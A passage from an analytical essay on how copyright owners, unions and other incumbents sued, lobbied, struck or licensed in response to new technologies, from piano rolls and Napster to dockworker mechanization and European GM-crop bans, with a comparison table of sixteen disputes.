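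There's also evidence that the labels were more willing to make deals than their critics allow. The Register reports that they were prepared to experiment with licensing Kazaa and LimeWire, but that the operators mostly preferred to stay outside the law. Fanning himself founded Snocap to turn file-sharing into a paid business, but he eventually gave up, and its assets sold cheaply in 2008. Licensed file-sharing may have failed partly because customers preferred a simple store or a streaming service.

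The labels didn't get paid for every later use, either. In 2000 a court ruled against MP3.com, which let people who owned a CD play its songs from the company's servers. Its founder, Michael Robertson, later started a service that let customers store their own music files online. In 2011 a judge ruled that the storage feature qualified for protection from liability. Apple had a license for a similar feature, but Google and Amazon offered theirs without one.

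### What innovators told Michael Carrier

For a 2012 article on what happened to innovation after Napster, Carrier interviewed 31 chief executives, founders and vice presidents from technology companies, venture capital firms and the recording industry. They included Hilary Rosen, who had run the RIAA, and several former label executives.

Many of them said investors avoided digital music after the ruling. One founder said his service could block close to 100 percent of the files that labels objected to, but the RIAA would accept only 100 percent. Another remembered a threat to sue him personally, in a case that would cost him $15 million to $20 million to defend. TorrentFreak's *How Big Music Threatened Startups and Killed Innovation* reports that someone from a label admitted to demanding advances so large that the companies would "go belly up." According to Geist's *Copyright and Innovation*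 (2012), Carrier concluded that the litigation had caused losses of innovation, venture capital, markets, licensing and "magic."

The RIAA's general counsel objected that the quotations were anonymous and lacked context. Carrier (2013), in *Copyright and Innovation*, replied that he had sent all 31 people the quotes he planned to use. Twenty-eight confirmed them or suggested small corrections, and the law review checked the other three against recordings. This is good evidence that thequotes are accurate, but weaker evidence that the people quoted were right about the cause, since a founder whose company failed has an obvious reason to blame the labels.

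The abstract in Copyright Evidence's *Carrier (2012)* calls the Napster ruling an ideal setting for "a natural experiment," but the study has no comparison group. Technology stocks began to crash in March 2000, four months before the first injunction, and investors pulled out of many internet businesses that had nothing to do with music. To separate the ruling's effect from the crash's, we'd need to know whether funding for digital music fell further than funding for similar startups that didn't depend on copyright owners. Google paid for the research, according to *Innovation trumped by copyright law* (2012), a Rutgers University press release. At the time, Google was a defendant in two major copyright cases. The funding doesn't make the interviews unreliable, but readers should know about it.

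Masnick points to a better-designed study by the economist Josh Lerner. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled for Cablevision, a cable company that let customers record programs on its servers instead of a box at home. Lerner compared venture investment in the United States and Europe before and after the decision, and estimated that American cloud-computing companies received an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion over two and a half years. This supports Carrier's view that copyright rulings affect investment, though it concerns a different industry and a ruling that favored the technology company.

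Marks, the RIAA's counsel, also disputed the claim that innovation had largely stopped. In *Debunking the "Stifling Innovation" Myth*, he reports that US digital music revenue grew from less than $200 million to more than $4 billion in nine years, and that the number of licensed services increased tenfold in a decade. He adds that venture capitalists put more money into media and entertainment after the Grokster ruling. Carrier answers that this category is too broad to show much about digital music, since it includes sports facilities and television sets. The growth in licensed services also doesn't show how quickly their number would have grown if the labels had been easier to deal with.

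Picker thinks the study asks too easy a question, because the history of piano rolls, radio and cable already shows that copyright affects new technology. He wants to know which rules would protect both. He doubts, for example, that shorter copyright terms would have helped Napster, whose young users mostly wanted recent songs. Carrier answers that he would start with statutory damages and personal liability. He argues that labels would exploit any vague standard to prolong lawsuits that startups can't afford.

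The two sides disagree most about what would have happened if Napster had won. Carrier's interviewees, including those from the labels, thought the labels would have been forced to make a deal. Marks asks why a company that had fought to avoid paying would volunteer to pay after winning. Sony didn't pay after it won. But Napster, unlike Sony, could have benefited from the labels' cooperation, for instance by offering authorized recordings of reliable quality. Something similar happened with YouTube.

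### YouTube and the value gap

YouTube opened to the public in 2005, and its users uploaded copyrighted songs and videos from the start. Unlike Napster, it kept the files on its own servers. But the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's "safe harbor" can shield a company from liability for files its users upload. To qualify, the company must remove infringing files when owners report them and close the accounts of repeat offenders. It can lose this protection if it knows about specific infringements and does nothing, but it doesn't have to search for them.

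This left owners with a veto over individual copies. If Dora's label reported a video containing "The Ferry Home," YouTube had to take it down, but another user could upload the song an hour later, and the label would have to find that copy too.

Warner Music made a deal with YouTube in 2006, before anyone had tested YouTube's safe harbor protection in court. Warner supplied its recordings, and software computed a "fingerprint" of each one, a set of numbers that identifies the recording even if the sound quality changes. YouTube's own system, Content ID, compares new uploads with these fingerprints. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video or leave it up and take a share of the advertising money. Owners no longer have to find each copy themselves, and a label can earn money from a fan's video without negotiating with the fan.

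Viacom, which owned MTV and Paramount, sued YouTube for $1 billion in 2007. According to the Jotwell review, Viacom accused YouTube of infringing 160,000 works, which put the maximum statutory damages at $24 billion. Google, which had bought YouTube in 2006, could afford to fight a suit that might have made a startup close at once. A district court ruled for YouTube in 2010. An appeals court sent the case back for more fact-finding in 2012, and YouTube won again in 2013. The companies settled in 2014.

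Labels still complain of a "value gap," meaning that YouTube's free service pays much less for music than services that need a license before they can offer a song. IFPI estimated that in 2016 audio streaming services brought labels about $3.9 billion from 212 million users, while video services built on user uploads brought $553 million from 900 million users. That's about $18 per user for audio and 61 cents for video. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because many audio users paid for subscriptions and some video users may have watched only an occasional music video. YouTube said it had paid the music industry more than $1 billion from advertising that year, which may include payments to songwriters and publishers.

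Even with those caveats, the labels' bargaining position was clearly weaker with YouTube than with Spotify. If a label can't agree with Spotify, Spotify loses its music, but if it can't agree with YouTube, users keep uploading the music and the label has to keep asking YouTube to remove it. Judging by YouTube, a Napster that had won in court might still have made a deal with the labels, but for less money.

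The European Union strengthened copyright owners' bargaining position in 2019. Article 17 of its copyright directive makes large upload services directly responsible for what their users post. A service must make its best efforts to get a license. If it can't, it must also make its best efforts to keep out works that owners have identified, and must stop people from reposting removed works. Users can still quote and parody. The rule gives owners back much of their veto, and Rosenblatt and Singer report that it led mainly to higher royalty rates in Europe. Their evidence comes from a music publishers' trade body that supported the change, and the contracts are private, so it's hard to know how much rates rose.

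American labels have asked Congress for something similar. A 2021 proposal would have required services to keep removed works from reappearing, and a 2022 bill would have required them to accommodate approved identification technology. Both failed after technology companies opposed them.

### Google Books: a license the court refused

Google began scanning library books in 2004 to make their text searchable. The Authors Guild and several publishers sued in 2005, and in 2008 the two sides proposed a settlement. Google would pay $125 million, including at least $45 million for books it had already scanned without permission. It could sell access to millions of out-of-print books and show advertising beside them. Copyright owners would receive 63 percent of the revenue through a new collecting society, and Google would keep 37 percent.

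The settlement would have worked much like a compulsory license. It was a class action, so it covered nearly everyone with a US copyright interest in the books, including people who had never heard of it. An owner could withdraw, but Google could have used the out-of-print books of anyone who stayed silent. This would have been especially valuable for "orphan works," whose owners nobody can find. A competitor would have had no practical way to get the same rights.

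Judge Denny Chin rejected the Google Books settlement in March 2011, after objections from the Justice Department, foreign governments, competitors and many authors. He thought it would give Google rights to future uses that went far beyond the scanning and search at issue in the lawsuit. He also thought Congress, not private parties, should decide how to handle orphan works. He suggested including only copyright owners who opted in, but the two sides never reached such a deal. The publishers settled separately in 2012.

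The Authors Guild continued its suit and lost. Chin ruled for Google on fair use in 2013, an appeals court agreed in 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016. Authors got nothing for the scanning, though they might have shared 63 percent of a new business.

Owners also gave up less than they would have under the 2008 settlement. The fair use ruling doesn't allow Google to sell whole books, which was the most valuable use in that deal, so owners can still veto it. The public lost something too, because many out-of-print books that Google could have sold in full are still available on Google Books only as snippets.

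## What happened to opponents who had nothing to license?

The musicians who accompanied silent films couldn't claim, as songwriters and film studios did, that a company was using their work without paying. When a theater replaced its orchestra with a soundtrack, it stopped hiring the musicians and no longer used their work. People in this position sometimes got paid anyway, but they needed another way to make a company pay.

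### Theater musicians and sound film

Leiter (1953), in *The Musicians and Petrillo*, credits silent films with a tenfold increase in the number of theater musicians, to about 22,000 in 1926. They made up nearly a fifth of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), the main musicians' union. That year Warner Brothers introduced New York audiences to the Vitaphone, which synchronized a phonograph disc with a film.

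Fifteen musicians at $60 a week cost a theater $46,800 a year. Installing sound equipment in a theater with 2,500 to 3,500 seats cost at most $15,000, so the equipment could pay for itself in about four months, not counting running costs. More than 19,000 musicians worked in theaters in 1929, but fewer than 14,000 did a year later, and the number eventually settled at around 5,000. *The Birth of the Talkies* cites a government estimate from 1931 that 9,885 theater musicians, about half the total, had lost their jobs in two years. The Depression added to the losses, but at those prices theaters would probably have dropped most orchestras even in a strong economy.

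The union did have contracts with the theaters, some with several years left, and some owners paid the union to end them early. Once a contract expired, the owner owed nothing. Striking didn't help either, because a theater with sound equipment could open without musicians. The union's president, Joseph Weber, admitted in 1931 that the union could no longer strike successfully.

Weber appealed to the public instead. A 2 percent tax on members had raised $1.5 million by the end of 1928, according to *Musicians vs the Talkies*, an article from Local 802, the union's New York branch. The union bought advertisements in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines. One advertisement showed a robot ripping the strings from a harp while a dog howled. In 1930 the union founded the Music Defense League, which people could join by mailing in a coupon, and more than three million coupons arrived. Leiter puts the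 League's cost at nearly $1 million over two years. The League spent more than $500,000 on advertisements, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*.

Leiter thinks the campaign slowed the job losses slightly. His evidence that it influenced the public is thin, though, and includes a newspaper reporter's interviews with six people. Mailing a coupon was also easy, so three million coupons didn't mean that three million people would stay away from sound films. And the advertisements asked for live music, not compensation, so even a successful campaign wouldn't have led to a payment.

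The union's one other option was to have musicians stop playing on the soundtracks, which several local branches, especially the one in St. Louis, wanted. But Weber thought no union could block a technology permanently, and he feared that the studios would offer players guaranteed salaries to leave the union.

The pay figures support his claim. Sound films had created only about 200 studio jobs, each paying $500 a week, or $100,000 a week in total. The studios could have doubled that pay for about a tenth of what theater musicians together were earning in 1929. The union voted against a recording ban at its 1928 and 1929 conventions.

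### The recording ban of 1942

James Petrillo, who led the union's Chicago branch, was already making a different argument in 1929. He thought musicians had a special right to protect themselves because, unlike other workers who lost jobs to machines, they made the recordings that replaced them. He became the union's president in 1940.

*Sound Work* (2013) explains that by then the union's main complaint was about records being played on radio and in jukeboxes. Performers had no legal right to charge for this, but record companies still needed musicians to make new records. Petrillo therefore pressured the companies, although radio stations and jukebox operators were the ones replacing live musicians.

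On August 1, 1942, union musicians stopped recording. The ban covered even symphony orchestras, according to Local 802 AFM's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016). University of Maryland Libraries' *The Recording Ban of 1942* describes record companies stockpiling recordings in the preceding weeks and searching their back catalogs for possible hits.

In February 1943 the union proposed that record companies pay it a fixed royalty on every record, which it would distribute to unemployed musicians. Local 802 AFM's *The Silence Was Deafening* reports that the companies refused to pay into a fund that the union alone would control. They asked the National War Labor Board, which handled wartime labor disputes, to order the musicians back to work. The Board eventually did, and President Roosevelt appealed to Petrillo personally, but Petrillo kept the ban in place.

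The companies that most needed new records settled first. Decca had no other business and signed in September 1943, as DownBeat (2024) recounts. Capitol, founded only in 1942, had few old recordings to reissue, so it also settled early, according to the University of Oregon's *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes*. Victor and Columbia held out for another year because their parent companies owned thriving radio networks.

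Victor and Columbia signed in November 1944. According to worldhistory.us, a general history site, they signed then because the government had begun to lift its wartime limits on shellac, the material used for records, and they feared that Decca would flood the market. That explanation is plausible, though the site isn't a strong source. If it's right, competition among record companies helped the union as much as the shortage of new music did.

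The fee ranged from a quarter of a cent on a 25-cent record to two cents on a $2 record, according to Motion Picture Herald (1944). That's 1 percent of the price at both ends. The music publishers' two cents a song didn't depend on the price of the record.

### Who got the money

The fee went into a union fund that paid for live performances, not to the musicians who played on the records. By the American Federation of Musicians' own account, the fund became the largest single employer of live musicians in the world when it began paying out in 1947. Local 802 is much less admiring in its article on Petrillo, noting that he had sole discretion over the money and that the ban had cost the striking musicians millions of dollars in wages.

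Congress reacted to the union's power by limiting it. The Lea Act of 1946 restricted the union's bargaining with broadcasters, and AFM Local 655's *Membership Benefits* describes it as retaliation for Petrillo's strikes against radio stations. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 went further by prohibiting most payments from employers to union representatives, with exceptions for certain trust funds, so a fund that the union controlled alone could not continue.

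Petrillo called a second recording ban when the contracts expired at the end of 1947, and it lasted most of 1948. The settlement kept the fee but put an independent trustee in charge of the money. This resembles what happened to ASCAP, since in both cases the government objected less to the payment than to the power of the organization collecting it.

Musicians who made records for a living objected that their work was paying for other people's concerts. In 1955 Petrillo negotiated larger payments to the funds but no increase in the basic pay for recording. After a strike in 1958, some Los Angeles musicians formed a rival union. During the 1950s the AFM also redirected part of the money to pensions and to a separate fund for recording musicians.

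It's unclear whether the bans helped musicians as a group. According to the University of Oregon's account, the first ban sped up the decline of big bands, which the war had already weakened, and the rise of solo singers. Most singers weren't in the union and could keep recording. The union may therefore have won a fund for unemployed instrumentalists while making audiences less interested in instrumental music.

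### Selling the work rules on the Pacific docks

Dockworkers on the Pacific Coast had more leverage than theater musicians because nobody could load a ship without them. After a long strike in 1934, their union, which became the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), won rules on how much cargo a sling could carry and how many men had to work at each hatch. These rules made new machinery much less attractive, since an employer might have to keep paying men it no longer needed.

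The employers' group, the Pacific Maritime Association, had offered since the early 1950s to share the savings from mechanization. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1966) describes the talks. In 1959 the employers put $1.5 million into a fund in return for permission to introduce labor-saving devices, but they still couldn't reduce the size of work gangs. In 1960 they offered guaranteed earnings in exchange for much more freedom to change how the work was done. The two sides then had to agree on what the employers were "buying" and at what price, and they signed a deal that October.

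The main changes to the work rules were:

| Subject | Before 1960 | After the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sling loads | A limit of 2,100 pounds for many goods | The old limit only for loads that dockworkers built under unchanged conditions; otherwise, whatever was safe and practical |
| Moving cargo between truck and ship | Dockworkers had to unload goods onto the pier and put them on another pallet | Direct transfer allowed |
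| Men in the hold at each hatch | Eight, with four resting at a time | At least four, rising to six for unloading by hand and eight for loading by hand |

In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years. Together with the 1959 money, this came to $29 million. They couldn't use mechanization as a reason to lay off fully registered workers. If new methods cut average work in a port below 140 hours over four weeks, the fund made up the difference. A worker who retired at 65 with 25 years' service received $7,920 on top of a pension.

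The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) also shows that the employers feared work stoppages. For each day that the union stopped work in violation of the deal, they could withhold up to $13,650, or about one day's share of the annual payment. The earnings guarantee covered losses caused by machines, but not those caused by a fall in trade in a weak economy.

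### Who gained from the deal

The feared shortage of work didn't occur during the first agreement. The parties had set aside $11 million for the earnings guarantee, and at the end of 1966 they distributed the unused money. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977) reports that 8,726 longshoremen received about $1,223 each. That comes to $10.7 million, so the guarantee had paid out very little.

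The number of longshoremen, clerks and foremen in the union fell about 31 percent, from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975. The Bureau attributes the decline to rising productivity, especially from containers, which spread in the late 1960s. Because hiring was limited, most of the reduction came from not replacing people who left.

*Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (Air Freight News, 2023) summarizes a book in which Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, compared the coasts. Between 1960 and 1970, registered jobs fell by 10 percent on the Pacific Coast and by 35 percent on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, where dockworkers had resisted mechanization more. Growing trade with Asia brought more cargo to Pacific ports, so the difference doesn't show that the agreement saved jobs. Fairley was also judging an agreement he had helped negotiate.

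Employers seem to have done very well. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* estimates that the industry saved about $200 million between 1960 and 1966, nearly seven times what it paid into the fund. Neither side knew in 1960 how large the savings would be. The same account says that union leaders were isolated from the rest of the labor movement and thought they could not delay mechanization indefinitely. If so, $29 million may have been a reasonable price for rules they expected to lose anyway.

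The harshest criticism came from Stan Weir, who had worked on the San Francisco docks as a "B man," a regular worker who paid union dues but couldn't vote. In *B Men and Automation* (1967), Weir complains that B men helped earn the money for the fund and received nothing from it. He was one of 82 B men whom the union and employers expelled in 1963, so he had strong personal reasons to dislike the deal. But the official terms confirm that only fully registered workers benefited.

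Weir also reports that accidents rose 20 percent in the agreement's first year, while they fell slightly on the East Coast. He blames heavier loads and smaller gangs, and says the deal abolished the sling limit even for cargo that men moved by hand. The written agreement did keep the limit for hand-built loads where nothing else had changed, but adding either men or machines counted as a change, so the protection was weak. One year of accident figures isn't much evidence, but the union's conduct suggests the complaint had some basis. By 1963 the union was demanding that employers bring in more machines to relieve the men, and in 1965 an arbitrator ordered them to do so.

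In 1966 the two sides renewed the agreement with a new fund of $34.5 million over five years. Weir says 42 percent of voting members opposed it, and the Bureau confirms that four large ports rejected it. Containers then reduced the work so much that the union struck for 134 days in 1971 and 1972. It won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered workers.

The employers also agreed to pay $1 a ton on certain containers that other workers packed or unpacked. Businesses that used those other workers complained, and a judge ruled the charge illegal, according to a 1974 supplement to the Bureau's *Wage Chronology*. The dockworkers could bargain over their own jobs, but charging for work that had moved elsewhere was much harder.

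### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Money mattered much less in Europe's dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops. Opponents' main demand was to keep the crops out of European fields, and most European governments eventually did so.

For years, European Union approval to grow a GM crop applied in every member country. The Conversation's *Why Europe will let member states opt out of GM crops* explains that governments opposed to the crops therefore worked to block approvals altogether. This led to an unofficial moratorium from 1999 to 2003. According to The Conversation's *GM crops an uneasy truce hangs over Europe*, the World Trade Organization condemned the moratorium after pressure from the United States and Canada, and in 2013 a European court condemned the European Commission, the EU's executive, for further delays.

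Neither ruling led to much planting. By 2015 European farmers were growing only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize called MON810, mainly in Spain and Portugal. Scientific American's *New E.U. Law Lets Nations Ban Gene-Modified Crops* reports that no other GM grain had won approval for cultivation since MON810 in 1998, and that Germany, France and Italy had banned even that one. Opponents who lost in a trade tribunal or a court could still block planting because the companies needed approval from officials who kept postponing it.

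The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) gave national governments a firmer legal basis for restricting or prohibiting the cultivation of GM crops in their territory, even crops the EU had approved. Governments couldn't cite health or environmental risks if the EU's food safety authority had approved the crop, but they could cite other reasons, such as farm policy. By October 1, 2015, 15 of the 28 members were seeking to keep GM crops out of all or part of their territory, according to *15 EU nations opt to stay GMO-free* (2015). Britain wanted a ban for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland but not for England.

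*Cultivation Restrictions for Genetically Modified Plants* (Winter, 2016) describes the directive as an attempt to settle the conflict by letting countries differ. Unlike a compulsory license, the directive let each country decide whether to permit cultivation at all.

Scholars disagree about why the opposition lasted. Tagliabue (2020), in *The EU legislation on "GMOs" between nonsense and protectionism*, points out that Europe imports enormous quantities of GM grain and legumes for animal feed while largely banning their cultivation. Safety concerns alone don't explain this well, and neither does protectionism. A planting ban keeps out foreign seed companies, but it also denies European farmers a seed that their foreign competitors can use, and those competitors can still sell their grain in Europe. A better explanation may be that livestock farmers depended on cheap feed and would have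 fought an import ban, while few crop farmers needed GM seed badly enough to fight for it.

In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), the technology scholar Calestous Juma covers both GM crops and the musicians' recording bans. He argues that people oppose a new technology mainly because they expect to lose something by it, rather than because it is new. The loss may be income, a way of life or a sense of identity. This helps explain why such different groups resisted, but not which of them would accept money.

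Money can make up for some losses from GM crops. Suppose a farmer earns an extra €5,000 a year by selling maize as GM-free, and pollen from a neighbor's GM maize makes that impossible. A payment of €5,000 a year would replace the lost income. But someone who thinks GM crops damage wildlife, or give seed companies too much control over food, would still object after being paid. Paying one objector also wouldn't satisfy the others, and no organization had the authority to accept money on behalf of all of them.

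### Why some kinds of power produced payments

Record companies needed more recordings to grow, and Petrillo controlled the musicians who made them, so the companies had a reason to pay and keep his members working. Old recordings and singers who could perform without a band limited his power, and it took him 27 months to overcome both. Weber would have had similar control over soundtracks, but the studios needed so few musicians that they could probably have hired them away.

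The dockworkers had power because they could disrupt work that employers were trying to do with fewer people. A strike is most valuable before the machines arrive, and the ILWU sold its rules while ships still needed large gangs. Theater musicians had a similar opportunity in the late 1920s, when their contracts were in force and most theaters had no sound equipment. Leiter says Weber didn't know what to do at first and so did nothing. An early deal might have won severance pay, though theater owners could also have waited for the contracts to expire.

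Opponents who can get a technology banned can also end up being paid, but only if the people with the power to lift the ban prefer money to the ban. American broadcasters supported looser rules for cable television in return for copyright fees. In Europe, governments controlled the bans on GM crops, and many of their voters wanted no planting at any price. Those voters wanted something close to what Calabresi and Melamed call inalienability, a rule that forbids any sale.

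## What predicts whether a group sues, lobbies or licenses?

Musicians and dockworkers won payments when they could withhold something an employer needed. The table below lists their disputes alongside the copyright disputes so readers can look for what else the groups that won payments had in common.

Years run from the start of the dispute to the ending, or from the launch of the service if a license came first. "Law" is the side the law favored shortly before the ending. "Input" means the incumbent could withhold something the challenger needed. "Income" is what the technology seemed to do to the incumbent's existing earnings, and "visible" means the incumbent could find out who was using its work or replacing its labor. These codes are judgments, and some could reasonably go the other way.

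| Dispute | Responses, in order | Ending | Years | Law | Input | Organized | Income | Existing users | Visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songs on piano rolls | License one maker, sue its rival, lobby | Compulsory license | 7 (1902–09) | Challenger | No | Yes | Gain | Few | Yes |
| Songs on radio | Offer licenses, sue | Blanket license | About 8 (1923–31) | Incumbent | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Many | Yes |
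| Recordings on AM and FM | Sue, lobby | No payment yet | 86 so far (from 1940) | Challenger | No | Divided | Gain | Many | Yes |
| Cable television | Lobby, sue, bargain | Compulsory license | About 18 (to 1976) | Challenger | Yes, through the FCC | Yes | Loss | Many | Yes |
| Photocopying | Sue, license, sue again | Blanket license for companies | 10 (1968–78) | Unclear | No | Yes, from 1978 | Unclear | Many | No |
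| Home audio taping | Protest, lobby | Free use | 17 (1967–84) | Unclear | No | Yes | Mixed | Many | No |
| Video recorders | Sue, lobby | Free use | 8 (1976–84) | Unclear | No | Yes | Mixed | Many | No |
| Digital tape | Negotiate, sue, lobby | Levy | 5 (1987–92) | Unclear | No | Yes | Loss | Few | No |
| Napster | Sue | Shutdown | 2 (1999–2001) | Incumbent | No | Yes | Loss | Many | Yes |
| On-demand streaming | License | Negotiated license | 1 (2001–02) | Incumbent | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Few | Yes |
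| YouTube | License, sue, lobby | Negotiated license | 1 (2005–06) | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Mixed | Many | Partly |
| Google Books | Sue, negotiate | Free use | 11 (2005–16) | Unclear | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Theater musicians and sound film | Advertise | No payment | About 3 (1928–31) | No right | No | Yes | Loss | Many | Yes |
| Studio musicians and records | Strike | Fee to a union fund | 2 (1942–44) | No right | Yes | Yes | Loss | Many | Yes |
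| Dockworkers and machinery | Bargain | Payment to a fund | Under 10 (to 1960) | No right | Yes | Yes | Loss | Few | Yes |
| GM crops in Europe | Lobby | Bans in much of Europe | 16 (1999–2015) | Challenger | Yes, through governments | No | Not the main issue | Few | Yes |

Nine of the sixteen disputes ended in some kind of payment. The cases are not a random sample, so that share means little by itself, but comparisons between the rows are still useful.

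### Most owners try more than one response

Only five of the twelve copyright disputes began with a lawsuit, although the usual account is that owners sue first and take money later. Five others began with a license, an offer or a negotiation, and two with lobbying or protest. In ten of the twelve, owners used at least two responses. Even against Napster, BMG made a deal while the other major labels continued their lawsuit.

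What a group tries first depends a good deal on its legal position. The musicians and dockworkers had no right a court could enforce against a machine, so they advertised, went on strike or bargained. Copyright owners sometimes used private pressure too. According to Rosenblatt and Singer, after the cassette levy failed, record labels threatened to pull their advertising from radio stations that played whole albums and from magazines that printed advertisements for blank tape beside those for music.

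Rights holders who lose in court often turn to Congress. They lost in court over piano rolls, AM and FM airplay, cable, photocopying, video recorders and Google Books. Congress gave them a fee about a year after the piano-roll ruling and less than three years after the second cable ruling, but it has never given record labels a fee for AM and FM airplay or film studios a levy on video recorders.

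Publishers built a licensing business after one of them lost a lawsuit over photocopying. Rosenblatt, in the Copyright Clearance Center's *Copyright Law*, dates the dispute to 1959, when the first production Xerox machine appeared. By 1966, Xerox estimated that Americans were making 14 billion copies a year. The medical publisher Williams & Wilkins sued the US government in 1968 over the copying of journal articles at two federal medical institutions, and lost because the court considered copying for nonprofit research fair use.

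Congress encouraged publishers to make permission quick, easy and reasonably priced. Some publishers and users then founded the Copyright Clearance Center, which in 1978 began selling companies a license to copy from many journals. Some companies bought it, while others, including the oil company Texaco, argued that their copying was fair use. Journal publishers sued Texaco in 1985 and won on appeal in 1995. The judges rejected fair use partly because the center's license was available, and many more companies then signed up.

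The license mattered because judges in a fair use case consider the effect on the copyright owner's market. Photocopying an article without permission costs the publisher a license fee only if the company could have bought a license. Because the publishers set up the license first, a judge could later count the lost fees as harm to their market.

This is the best support in the record for Ginsburg's idea that owners do better in court when they ask for money. But it's only one case, and most of the labels that beat Napster had refused to license it. The center also has a financial interest in this history because it sells the license.

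### When start-ups make deals with incumbents

Research on start-ups has larger samples than the copyright record. In *When Does Start-Up Innovation Spur the Gale of Creative Destruction?*, Gans, Hsu and Stern (2002) asked when start-ups compete with established firms and when they cooperate with them through licensing, alliances or acquisition. They expected start-ups to cooperate more when they controlled their intellectual property, when deals were cheap to arrange, and when entering the market alone was expensive.

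The sample was 118 projects that had reached the market in five high-technology sectors. Venture capitalists had funded almost half, and a federal grant program for small firms had funded the rest. A project counted as cooperative if it earned money from licensing or selling intellectual property, or if another company had acquired the firm behind it. About a third of the projects were cooperative. The share was more than half in biotechnology but only about a fifth in industrial equipment.

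Holding at least one patent raised the estimated chance of cooperation by 23 percentage points. High costs of going it alone raised it by about 18 points. Only 4 of the 28 projects with neither feature led to cooperation, compared with 14 of the 25 projects with both. Venture funding, a proxy for easier access to partners, added about 17 points, but that result weakened with controls for factors such as firm size.

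The measure of going it alone is the weakest part of the study. The researchers asked executives how important it was to control manufacturing, distribution, branding and servicing, and treated a lower rating as a sign that the firm couldn't get these things at a reasonable cost. But an executive might also rate distribution low because it didn't matter much for that product.

A second study, *Dynamic Commercialization Strategies for Disruptive Technologies* (2014), is about timing. Marx, Gans and Hsu used about 15,000 pages of trade journals to follow 579 speech-recognition firms from 1952 to 2010. They wanted to know what happened to firms with "disruptive" technologies, which start out worse by the standard most customers care about but improve quickly.

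They chose three such technologies: software that ran without special hardware, systems that listened only for a few key words, and systems that let people speak without keeping to a list of allowed phrases. When they entered the industry, firms that adopted one of these within three years of its introduction had systems that could recognize, on average, only about half as many words as other firms' systems.

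About 15 of the 118 early adopters (12.7 percent) began by competing with established firms and later cooperated with them, compared with about 36 of the other 461 firms (7.8 percent). In a model that followed firms year by year, those that started out competing were about four times as likely to switch to cooperation if they had adopted a disruptive technology. The result held when the researchers stopped counting acquisitions as cooperation. They found no similar link with switches from cooperation to competition, and they caution that their results don't necessarily show cause and effect.

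One of the firms, Vlingo, first offered a speech-recognition app directly to smartphone users and later licensed its technology to phone makers. Its co-founder said the app had proved the technology worked. This suggests that delay can have a non-legal cause, since an incumbent may not know at first whether a new technology is worth paying for.

The speech-recognition study comes closest to testing "fight first, settle later" on a whole industry, including its forgotten firms, but about seven in eight of the early adopters never switched from fighting to settling. "Competing" in the study also meant selling a product, not facing a lawsuit or a lobbying campaign.

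In both studies, the newcomer owned the technology and the incumbent might pay for it. When a music service needs a label's recordings, the newcomer pays the incumbent instead. Firms probably still make deals when they can't easily replace what the other side has, but the percentages from the studies don't apply here.

### Which predictors hold up?

Six factors with at least two values each can combine in at least 64 ways, so sixteen disputes are too few to separate their effects. The table can still show which factors often fail to predict payment. The factors are listed from best supported to worst.

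Control of an input the challenger needed was the best predictor of payment in these disputes. Five of the six disputes in which the incumbent could withhold such an input ended in payment, compared with three of the nine in which it couldn't. YouTube, where owners had partial control, also ended in payment. The most convincing comparison is between theater and studio musicians, who belonged to the same union and had no legal right over either technology. Only the studio musicians could withhold something a company needed. The comparison is imperfect because the union had a different president by the time of the recording ban and the country was at war. The main counterexample is GM crops. European governments could withhold permission to plant them, but many voters wanted a ban rather than money.

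The next predictor is the number of existing users. Four of the five technologies with few users led to payment, compared with five of the ten with many. Congress put a levy on digital tape recorders, which few people owned, but not on ordinary cassette recorders. According to Rosenblatt and Singer, a federal study found around 1980 that a fifth of Americans taped music at home.

A large audience doesn't guarantee a license. YouTube had an estimated 50 million users when Google bought it, about the same as Napster at its peak, but the labels licensed YouTube and shut Napster down. Who would have to pay may matter more. Radio stations, cable systems, companies with photocopiers and YouTube were all businesses that could pay on behalf of their users, while a fee on cassette or video recorders would have raised the price for households.

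Legal clarity does little to predict whether a dispute ends in payment. Four of the seven disputes in which the law clearly favored one side ended in payment, as did three of the six in which it was unclear. Clear rulings came shortly before the compulsory licenses for piano rolls and cable, but the 1940 ruling on radio was just as clear and the labels still haven't secured payment. The law predicts what a group will try better than what it will get. The patent result gives somewhat more support for using the law to predict outcomes, although it concerns whether a firm has a right at all, not how certain people are about the law.

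The ability to detect use seems to affect the form of payment more than whether anyone pays. Publishers couldn't see what employees copied inside a company, and songwriters couldn't see what people taped at home. The publishers got a blanket license and the songwriters got a levy, neither of which requires counting each copy. Anyone with a radio can hear a station play a record, but the station still doesn't pay the label.

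In theory, a new technology's effect on the incumbent's income should matter a great deal, but these cases are a poor test of that. The joint-profit condition applies only to incumbents with a veto, and most of these groups didn't have one. The condition fits the broadcasters' refusals to let cable systems import distant stations in the late 1960s, and it also fits streaming. In the five years or so after Spotify reached the United States, the labels' streaming revenue grew more than fivefold while their download revenue fell by almost half, so streaming added more revenue than it displaced. The video recorder is harder to explain, because studios sued over a machine that later helped make them a lot of money. They may have misjudged how it would affect their income. We would need to know what incumbents expected at the time to test the theory, and usually we know only what happened.

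Organization comes last because it hardly varies. Nearly every group in the table had a trade association, a union or a few dominant firms. Theater musicians were well organized and still got nothing, so organization isn't enough. It's hard to say whether organization is necessary, because an unorganized group may never have fought a dispute that anyone recorded.

### Are disputes being settled faster?

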